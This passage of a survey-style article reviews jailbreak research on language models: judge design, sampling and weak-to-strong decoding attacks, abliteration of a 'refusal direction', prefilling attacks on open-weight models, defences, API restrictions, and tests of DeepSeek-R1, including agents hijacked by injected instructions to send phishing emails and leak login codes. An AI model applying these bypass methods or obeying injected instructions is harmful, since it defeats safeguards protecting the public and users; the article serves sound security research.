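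The GCG row also shows why comparing figures across benchmarks can mislead. Searching for a separate suffix for each request succeeded 32% of the time on this Llama 2 model in HarmBench, but 3% of the time here. Chao and colleagues attribute the generally lower GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge.

### Judges that counted useless answers

Many earlier papers counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a successful jailbreak. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

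Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests with answers that a person can check. A language model scores each response as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse but gets 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing has a score of 0.375. An older judge would have recorded it as a complete success.

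Five people rated 1,361 responses to check the judges. Few of the study's 17 jailbreaks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so the researchers added Dolphin to get enough harmful answers. Dolphin is a version of Mixtral that another developer had trained not to refuse requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for stock refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, while HarmBench's judge was off by 0.013 and StrongREJECT's by 0.012.

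Phrase-matching even tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for HarmBench's judge. Souly and colleagues propose that jailbreaks which get past refusals also tend to make the model less capable, an effect they found in two separate experiments. A jailbreak can therefore score very well on phrase-matching while reliably producing useless answers.

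Chao and colleagues found HarmBench's judge less reliable. It wrongly flagged 26.8% of the answers that their three experts considered harmless, and agreed with the experts only 78% of the time. But a third of their 300 examples were innocent requests that resembled harmful ones, and many of the judge's false alarms occurred there. HarmBench contains no such requests, so false alarms probably distort its ranking less than a 26.8% rate would. As the judge for their own benchmark, they chose Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt. It agreed with the experts about as often as GPT-4 did (91% and 90%), and because its weights are public, other researchers would notice if anyone changed it.

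### Newer models and the problem of exposure

The 2024 scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models in the table several times. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well. That assessment is based on sending the benchmark's requests directly to 81 models, without the original attacks or judge, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks have stopped working. Researchers still use the requests with newer attacks, as Cisco did with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and MLCommons, an industry consortium, has its own 2026 benchmark.

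*SoK*, a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), tried 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using 200 HarmBench requests. The average attack success rate was 17% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, all closed models. It was about 62% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, slightly higher than the 59% for the older GPT-3.5. The adaptive attack from JailbreakBench succeeded on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-V3, 5% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none of those to o1-mini. Among these newer models, the open-weight ones are less robust than the closed ones, which was not the case in 2024.

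HarmBench had been public for about a year when the newest of these models came out, so their developers could have trained on it. To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues wrote new requests that overlapped little with HarmBench. They also fine-tuned two weaker open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench to imitate this exposure.

| Average ASR | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
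| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, original | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two, trained on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Training the two models on HarmBench cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 27.9 percentage points on the benchmark and 26.1 points on the new requests, but they still did not catch up. Xu and colleagues conclude that recent gains come mainly from better data, training in several stages, and red-teaming (paid or in-house attempts to break a model before release), rather than from leaked test questions.

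The results support the weaker conclusion that simple exposure could in principle account for much of the newer models' advantage, since it closed about 70% of the gap on both sets of requests. But the improvement carried over almost fully to requests the models had not seen, which suggests they had learned to refuse more generally instead of memorising the test. The experiment didn't include harmless requests, so it is unknown whether the models had also started to refuse those.

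The data also have problems. Xu and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-7B as older than HarmBench, but the technical report they cite for it dates from December 2024, ten months after the benchmark, so the "unexposed" model may have been trained on it. The 13 results for the retrained Qwen on new requests are identical to those for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench. This is probably a copying error, and it makes at least one of the two averages unreliable.

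Even if the figures are right, the remaining gap of 10 to 12 points is between bare weights and closed services. Better training could explain it, as could any filters that OpenAI and Anthropic were running at the time.

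## 2024 onwards: attacks that need the weights or control over text generation

HarmBench could compare open and closed models only with attacks that work through ordinary messages. People who run a model on their own hardware also control how it generates text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added. The probability of an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, given a request x, is therefore

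P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Whoever runs the model can change the rule for picking tokens, alter their probabilities, write the first few tokens of the response, or edit the model's internal calculations. None of this requires a cleverly worded request, and closed services let outsiders do little of it.

### Sampling and altered probabilities

Most software that runs language models picks tokens partly at random, and users who download the weights can choose how random the picks are. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, exploited this on 11 open models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families. They left out the system prompt, generated answers to each harmful request under dozens of sampling settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful answer. The attack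 success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to more than 95%, with about a thirtieth of the computation the leading attacks needed.

The attack works partly because a model that nearly always refuses still gives some probability to agreeing. Suppose it would open with a refusal 97% of the time and with an agreement 3% of the time. If the software always picks the most likely opening, the model will always refuse. If the software instead samples openings according to their probabilities, the chance of at least one agreement in 50 tries is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. The 95% figure is based on the best of many answers, so it is a fair estimate of what someone with the weights would get by trying many times.

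The same approach succeeded on only 7% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose API also let users change the sampling. Control over sampling was therefore not enough to break every model at the time.

Other attacks change the probabilities themselves. Fine-tuning a very large model to remove its refusals takes more computing power than doing the same to a small one. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) avoids training the large model by using two small ones, one with its refusals intact and one without. In its simplest form, the attack multiplies the large model's probability for each token by a ratio:

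new probability ∝ P(large model) × P(small unsafe model) / P(small safe model).

Suppose the large model and the small safe model each open with an agreement 1% of the time, the small unsafe model does so 90% of the time, and all three otherwise refuse. The attack multiplies the large model's probability of each opening by the ratio of the unsafe model's probability to the safe model's. For agreement, the ratio is 90, which raises the large model's probability from 1% to 90%. For refusal, the ratio is 10/99, which lowers it from 99% to 10%.

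The influence of the small models fades as the answer continues, so the rest depends increasingly on the large model's own abilities. In the main example, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 steers the 70-billion-parameter version. Across five open models from three organisations, the method raised the share of harmful answers to over 99% on two sets of requests. The models need to share a vocabulary, and the attacker needs the large model's probabilities at each step. (The practical saving was modest for Llama 2, since Lermen and colleagues had fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.)

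### Abliteration and the refusal direction

As a model processes a request, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied these activations in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. If h stands for the activations at some point in the model, then the refusal direction r is the difference between two averages:

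r = average h for harmful requests − average h for harmless requests.

When the researchers added r to the activations for harmless requests, the models refused them. When they removed the part of h that points along r, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. The removal is a standard projection:

h′ = h − (h · r / ‖r‖²) r.

It doesn't change anything at right angles to r, so the model keeps most of its abilities. A user can also make the change permanent by editing the weights, without further training or examples of harmful answers. This edit, called abliteration, was much more effective than GCG in the test by Wan and colleagues. It requires access to the weights, or at least the ability to read and change activations, which closed services don't offer.

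Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the removal of the refusal direction on four small Llama and Gemma models. The models complied with 1% to 2.5% of 200 harmful requests when asked directly, and with 60% to 92% after the removal.

Researchers disagree about whether refusal depends on a single direction, and several recent studies have found multiple features that contribute to it. Removing one direction was still enough to disable most refusals, so the disagreement matters less for security. Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open" because they comply when part of the safety mechanism fails. They also found that six prompt-only jailbreaks weakened the activation along this direction by up to 83%. Prompt attacks and abliteration therefore seem to exploit some of the same weakness, although abliteration does so more directly and reliably.

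Abliterated models are easy to get because people publish them for download. By July 2026, the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel had published *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), which treats them as a separate problem.

### Why a few words can undo a refusal

Prefilling needs less expertise than abliteration. The attacker fixes the first few tokens of the answer, so the model's probabilities in the formula for P(answer | x) apply only to the remaining tokens. Software for running open-weight models routinely supports this.

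In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that the attack works because refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When the model starts by refusing, the rest of the answer follows from that start, but if something gets it past those tokens, its training does little to make it stop. Qi also led the 2023 study of fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

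They gave three kinds of evidence, mainly from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

- **Comparing probabilities.** On harmful answers, the chat model's probabilities differed from those of the original model, before any refusal training, mostly at the first few tokens. Further into the answer the two models were much more alike.
- **Making an untrained model refuse.** The original model gave harmful answers to 69% of requests. When the researchers started its answers with a three-word refusal, the rate fell to 5%, even though nobody had trained this model to be safe.
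- **Making a trained model comply.** The chat model complied with none of the requests when asked directly. After the first five tokens of a harmful answer it complied with 42%, and after 40 tokens with 57%.

The explanation also covers the attacks on sampling and probabilities. An unusual random pick near the start can lead the model into a harmful answer, and the weak-to-strong attack needs to steer the large model most strongly at the beginning. The explanation fits abliteration less well, because abliteration removes an internal signal rather than changing the start of the answer. Coalson and Hong's explanation, that refusal has no working backup inside the model, fits better.

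Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so that it learns to recover. After this training, attacks that prefilled 5 to 40 tokens of the answer succeeded only 3% to 5% of the time. The success rate of Huang and colleagues' sampling attack fell from 84% to 1% on one set of requests, and GCG's fell from 66% to 19% on another. Qi, Panda and colleagues also tried a fine-tuning method that limits how much the first few tokens of the model's answers can change, so that refusals would survive further training.

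Later tests showed more clearly that this remedy can make models refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong compared this kind of recovery training with other defences on five small models, using six jailbreaks. The training reduced the average ASR from about 28% to 11%, but only from 48% to 40% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 became very resistant, but its compliance with 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 98% to 26%. Some of its added robustness therefore came from refusing more in general, much as with Llama 2-Chat on JailbreakBench.

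### Prefilling on fifty open-weight models

By 2026 developers had known about prefilling for over two years, so recent models could have included a defence. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of the nonprofit institute FAR.AI tested 50 open-weight models from six developers for such a defence. The models included versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Kimi and GLM. The researchers tried 23 strategies for writing the opening of the model's response, with five versions of each, on 179 clearly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

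An attacker gets 115 attempts per request this way, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. This separates the effect of prefilling from the effect of trying many times, which makes the comparison better than many in the field. The researchers counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it gave substantial help.

Some models complied with requests that were simply repeated, without a prefill. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 eventually complied with 83% of requests this way, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next were the most resistant of the large recent models. With prefilling, the single best strategy worked on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and more than 90% of those to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. An attacker who tried all 23 strategies succeeded on nearly 100% of requests to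 almost every model. The exception among the large recent models was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%.

Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. In one Qwen family they were less safe.

Across six recent models, an opening that generically agreed to help worked on an average of 20% of requests, one that named the topic worked on 47%, and the best strategy worked on 74%. If refusals in these models depended only on the first few words, the generic agreement should have worked more often. The shallow-alignment explanation therefore probably fits Llama 2 better than it fits the models of 2026, which can still refuse after a simple agreement but often fail to after a more elaborate opening.

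#### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, which gives them a chance to detect a harmful request. This often did not prevent harmful output from Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, GLM and Kimi when researchers wrote the start of the reasoning. The model continued the reasoning with detailed harmful instructions, then refused in its final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because anyone running the weights can read the reasoning.

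OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was much harder to attack in this way. It gave harmful help on 25% of requests even when the attacker could try every strategy. Making the model skip its reasoning raised that figure to at least 99%, but also lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 96% by between 10 and 54 percentage points. An opening tailored to the way gpt-oss reasons worked on 92% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only about 5 points.

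Tailoring also helped against Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best general strategy worked on about 32% of requests and a tailored one on 55%, or 84% if the attacker also cut the model's reasoning short. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that the two models have better internal safeguards than earlier ones, but they protected considerably less well against an attacker who had studied the model.

#### How prefilling compares with abliteration

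Prefilling with all the strategies worked about as often as abliteration, which had success rates of 78% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, 92% on Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98% on gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.2 also compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers better 87% of the time for gpt-oss, but the abliterated ones better 86% and 92% of the time for the two Qwen models. Abliteration may therefore be worth the extra effort for some models, but for gpt-oss prefilling appears both easier and better.

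The requests mostly called for general information rather than difficult technical reasoning, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The success rates show that the safeguards failed, but they are weaker evidence of how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A test from November 2026 suggests that newer models still have the problem. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's new model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When the researchers put the same short text at the start of every answer, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The method worked in every threat area they tested.

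A developer who saw only the first figure could reasonably conclude that the refusal training had succeeded. The second figure means that an attacker needs only one short text, which anyone can share, rather than 115 attempts or a new opening for each request. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* makes the same point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Few people could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Most users will rent access from a hosting company, which can refuse prefilled answers or filter the model's output, although several companies' APIs support prefilling. An attacker blocked by a host can rent hardware and run the weights there.

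### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Coalson and Hong tried to fix the weakness behind abliteration. Their training method finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, then trains the model to refuse with that direction removed. The next round finds another direction, removes both, and trains the model again. After up to ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse. Throughout, the training keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

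| Model | Harmful answers when asked directly | With refusal direction removed | With direction removed, after the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 66.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 60.0% | 0.0% |

A different way of finding the direction worked somewhat better against the trained Llama 3, succeeding on 17% of requests. But removing all ten directions found during that model's training raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a variant where each training round removed only the latest direction, removing all ten from the trained model raised the rate to 97%. That model had learned several directions that could trigger a refusal, but they did not work independently.

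Against six prompt-based jailbreaks, the average ASR across five models fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defence reached 2.1%, and Coalson and Hong did not find the difference statistically significant. But their models complied with more harmless requests, 88.5% on average compared with 77.6%. Their training included 200 requests from the same set as some of the test requests, which probably helped.

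Prefilling was harder to stop. Its average success rate across the five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely by model. After training, the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B complied with at most 5.5% of prefilled requests, while Llama 3 still complied with 84% to 88%. A model can therefore have several independent internal routes to a refusal and still follow an opening written by someone else. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may also need training against prefilling.

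These results show that better training can raise resistance to attacks that go beyond the prompt, at least in small models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

### Closed services have withdrawn low-level access

Anthropic used to promote prefilling, telling customers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* that they had a "unique ability" to guide answers this way, for example to get a particular format or keep a character consistent in role-play. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported 100% attack success on every Claude model they tried, using either prefilling or a prompt developed on another model.

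Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 launched without the feature in February 2026, as did Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and code that uses prefilling can produce an error on Haiku 5.5, released in October. Anthropic gives no reason in the notes. Security is a plausible one, since the company's own tests had found that Opus 4.5 was still somewhat vulnerable to prefilling, but there may also have been technical reasons.

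The restriction also applies on at least one other company's cloud. In *All Claude models fail with HTTP 400*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported the error for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on Google's Vertex AI. The error arose in ordinary use, apparently because the API rejected an unfinished Claude message that the software had left at the end of a long conversation.

Anthropic has restricted other controls too. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 reject any change to the standard sampling settings. Users could turn off reasoning at most effort levels on Opus 5 but can't on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. This restriction rules out the approach that worked so well on gpt-oss. Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, so an attacker could not read harmful instructions that appeared there before a refusal.

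OpenAI has mainly restricted token probabilities. Its *Create chat completion* reference page warns that the available controls vary by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user quotes an API error message saying that reasoning models don't support token probabilities. Another post, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. But in *message.output_text.logprobs is empty when Structured Outputs (json_schema) is enabled in Responses API*, a customer reports getting probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. The customer wanted them to measure the model's confidence in its classifications, a harmless use that the restriction makes harder.

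Google's support for token probabilities is less clear. According to a forum reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Gemini did not yet support them through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface. Google offered them for some Gemini models through Vertex AI in 2025.

### How much of the gap comes from access?

Access to a model's internals explains none of the gap when an attacker can only send messages. Llama 2 resisted such attacks better than GPT-4 in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses nearly all direct requests. But when the attacker can also write the start of the answer, Kimi K3.1 Pro complies with nearly all of them.

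In the survey by Xu and colleagues, the adaptive attack that nearly always worked on DeepSeek-V3 and never on o1-mini was guided by token probabilities, which the API does not provide for o1-mini, a reasoning model. Part of that difference may therefore come from access rather than refusal training. But this was one of 13 attacks, and leaving it out would narrow the average gap between the two models only from about 45 percentage points to about 41. Most of this average gap must have another cause, unless limited access also weakened many of the other attacks.

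Nobody has published a comparison that prefills a current closed model and a current open one under the same conditions, which would settle the question for current models. The older evidence is mixed. The early Claude models failed completely against prefilling or reused prompts, and many open models also failed completely against prefilling. Opus 4.5 was more resistant than its predecessors while prefilling was still available, so training had probably improved as well.

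Withdrawing prefilling is a serving-side safeguard because Anthropic enforces it in its API, though it involves no classifier or monitoring. Since Opus 4.6, outsiders have been unable to test how Anthropic's new models respond to prefilling, so only the company can find out how vulnerable they would be to it if their weights leaked.

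## 2025: outside tests of DeepSeek-R1 and how they were received

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released R1 in January 2025. R1 was an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Within two weeks, several security companies had announced that it was very easy to jailbreak, and in September the US government published an evaluation with a similar result. The tests show that R1's safeguards were weak, but it is much less clear from them whether to blame its open weights, its developer or its training, and at least one American model did about as badly.

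### Fifty requests from HarmBench

On January 31, 2025, Cisco published a test that its researchers had run with the University of Pennsylvania on R1 and five other models. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and used an algorithm to search for a jailbreak for each one. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most likely next token, to make the results easier to reproduce. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

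The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of requests for which the algorithm found a jailbreak. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's true rate, calculated from Cisco's results.

| Model | Weights | Requests jailbroken | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 50 of 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
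| GPT-4o | Closed | 43 of 50 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 32 of 50 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 18 of 50 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 13 of 50 | 26% | 15–40% |

The intervals are wide because 50 is a small sample. If the algorithm would succeed on a share p of all HarmBench requests, the chance of 50 successes in 50 is p^50. That chance is about 0.5% if p is 90%, so R1's true rate was almost certainly higher than 90%. But it is 13% if p is 96%, so a model at 96% could easily have scored 100%. The lower limit for R1 is the value of p at which the chance falls to 2.5%:

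0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93.

The test therefore shows a clear difference between R1 and o1-preview, but not between R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The attack failed twice against Llama and never against R1. If the two models were equally weak, both failures would fall on Llama by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference between R1 and GPT-4o is harder to attribute to chance, because if those two models were equally weak, all seven failures would fall on GPT-4o less than 1% of the time.

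These calculations account only for chance in the selection of requests. Cisco did not say how many attempts the algorithm had on each request, and a different number could have changed every figure in the table.

Both open models did worse than all four closed ones, but the closed models ranged widely, from 26% to 86%, with OpenAI's two models at either end. Cisco credited o1's result to its "model guardrails", but the test couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of any filters around it.

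### Academic tests found a more mixed picture

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, ran a broader set of tests on five models. The four open models were DeepSeek's R1 and its non-reasoning model V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 to reason like R1. The fifth was OpenAI's closed reasoning model o3-mini. GPT-4o judged most of the answers.

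The first four rows of the table give the share of safe results, so higher is better. The last two give attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
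| 500 attempts to misuse a tool that runs code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| 200 simulated phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| Instructions hidden in or added to the input | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% | 15.5% |

The gap between R1 and o3-mini was very large for cyberattacks and phishing, but only about 17 points for jailbreaks, which also worked on o3-mini more than half the time. R1 was the least vulnerable of the four open models to jailbreaks. This makes R1 look less like an outlier among open models, but it doesn't contradict Cisco's result, because Zhou and colleagues used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts while Cisco's algorithm searched for one that worked.

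The o3-mini model fully answered 92.8% of 250 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 96.0% for R1, so its lead did not come simply from refusing everything.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation, the process that turned Llama 3.3 into R1-70B, made the model consistently less safe. Their results mostly support this. R1-70B did worse than Llama 3.3 in the first four tests and was more easily misled by injected instructions, although it was somewhat harder to jailbreak. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, which likely explains the decline. If so, a developer who wants a safe distilled model has to repeat some of the safety training after distillation.

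#### Harmful reasoning behind a safe answer

Zhou and colleagues judged R1's reasoning and its final answer separately. On the jailbreak prompts, R1's final answer was safe 33.2% of the time and its reasoning only 18.9%. (The first figure doesn't quite match the 73.9% success rate in the table, and they don't explain why.) On the general requests, the two rates were closer, at 51.6% and 48.5%.

In one of their examples, R1's reasoning went through ways of getting into an organisation's network before stating that this would be illegal, and R1 then refused. In milder cases, the reasoning identified the problem early and included only general information while looking for a safer way to help. A test that scores only final answers misses what the reasoning reveals in both kinds of case, so it makes R1 look safer than it is when someone can read the reasoning.

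Unsafe answers from the two R1 models were also more useful than those from their non-reasoning counterparts. In the phishing test, an automated grader rated R1's skill at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17.

Cisco employed two of the paper's co-authors and partly funded the work, so the paper isn't fully independent of the first test. But its figures don't look slanted against DeepSeek, since R1 does better on several of them than in Cisco's own test. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see what safety mechanisms surrounded o3-mini.

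#### A filter that stopped 44.8% of the inputs

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as a beta version of o3-mini. But OpenAI's policy filter blocked 44.8% of the test inputs, apparently before they reached the model, so the filter may account for part of the difference.

Filters are designed to block dangerous inputs, so this one may have stopped most of those that o3-mini would have answered badly. If it had blocked inputs at random, it would have cut the number of unsafe answers by a bit less than half, and the model would have had to be about 5.5 times as safe as R1 to account for the rest of the difference. The tenfold difference could therefore reflect a much safer model, a good filter around a mediocre one, or anything in between. The researchers were unsure whether OpenAI would keep the filter when it released the model to the public.

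#### Tests by security companies

Other security companies published results in the same few days. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that Palo Alto Networks had found it fairly easy to get hacking and phishing help from DeepSeek, and that Enkrypt AI had published a report on R1. Qualys (2025) reported that DeepSeek failed 61% of 891 checks.

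These companies sell protection for AI systems. Cisco does too, and its post recommended that businesses buy third-party guardrails. This commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, but a failure rate of 61% is hard to interpret without results from the same tests on other models, so these tests add little to the ones that included a proper comparison.

### The US government's evaluation

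On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It compared the DeepSeek models with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreaking technique, it still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the "U.S. reference models" complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as "U.S. frontier models" to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

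In agent hijacking, unlike jailbreaking, the user is usually the victim. In CAISI's hijacking tests, as NIST describes them, an agent starts on a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. In a simulated environment, DeepSeek's agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

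A ratio of 12 is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because models that follow 1% and 12% of such instructions are both fairly resistant. Press accounts of the full evaluation give some of the rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model wrote none. The difference was also large in absolute terms, at least for these two attacks.

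Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using their developers' APIs. That can be true only of the open-weight models, so filters may have affected the American results but probably not the DeepSeek results.

#### Where gpt-oss fits in

The gpt-oss result would be the most useful for explaining the gap. Like the DeepSeek models, gpt-oss is open-weight, but its American developer has a lot of experience with safety training. If it resisted the jailbreak when CAISI ran it without a filter, that resistance must come from its training.

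NIST's announcement gives no separate figures for gpt-oss on either security test. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss could have complied with at most 32% of requests, and only if the other three refused every one. The limit is lower if the average covers fewer models. Ticong reports a range of 5% to 12% for the American models, which would put gpt-oss at 12% or below. That range warrants some caution because Ticong's range for DeepSeek, 95% to 100%, excludes NIST's own figure of 94%.

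All of this assumes that gpt-oss was one of the "reference models" in the jailbreak test. NIST used the word "frontier" instead for the hijacking test, so the two tests may have used different comparison groups. If so, the hijacking test might have compared DeepSeek only with closed models.

So gpt-oss was probably much closer to the closed American models than to DeepSeek against this jailbreak, which would fit the training explanation well. That would not make gpt-oss robust in general, since Struppek and colleagues later got it to comply with more than 90% of requests by writing the start of its answers.

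### Headlines and a reversed figure

Most headlines about the Cisco test correctly reported DeepSeek-R1's 100% attack success rate but left out the models that came close to it. Dyos (2025), in the Fortune report *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, compared it only with the 26% for o1-preview. The report didn't mention that the same attack had worked 96% of the time on Llama and 86% on GPT-4o. Several commenters on Cisco's post had noticed these higher rates in its chart.

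Some coverage also misstated what the researchers did. Dyos described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but the researchers used 50 harmful requests and an algorithm that searched for a way to get each one answered. Cisco's statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" could easily be misunderstood the same way. R1 refused many undisguised harmful requests, and Zhou and colleagues judged about half of its answers to their general set to be safe.

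*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the widely respected Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly reports the attack success rates (ASRs) of GPT-4o (86%) and Gemini (64%) as the shares of harmful prompts they blocked. If GPT-4o had blocked 86%, its ASR would have been 14%, but SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives ASRs of 26% for o1 and 36% to 96% for the other four American models. The error makes GPT-4o appear to be the strongest model in the test, when it was one of the weakest.

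### Did cheap training make R1 unsafe?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient methods, including reinforcement learning, having the model evaluate its own chain of thought, and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's table gives little support for this. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and o1-preview was the most robust model in the test. Llama 3.1 405B, which was not a reasoning model, was nearly as vulnerable as R1.

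According to Cisco, DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from R1. If so, distillation had no effect on R1 itself and can't explain its result. It may well have made the smaller models less safe, as the comparison of R1-70B with Llama 3.3 suggests.

Comparing R1 with V3 is a better way to test whether reasoning training did the damage, because DeepSeek made both and V3 is the non-reasoning one. The results conflict:

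- *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1's reasoning, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3.
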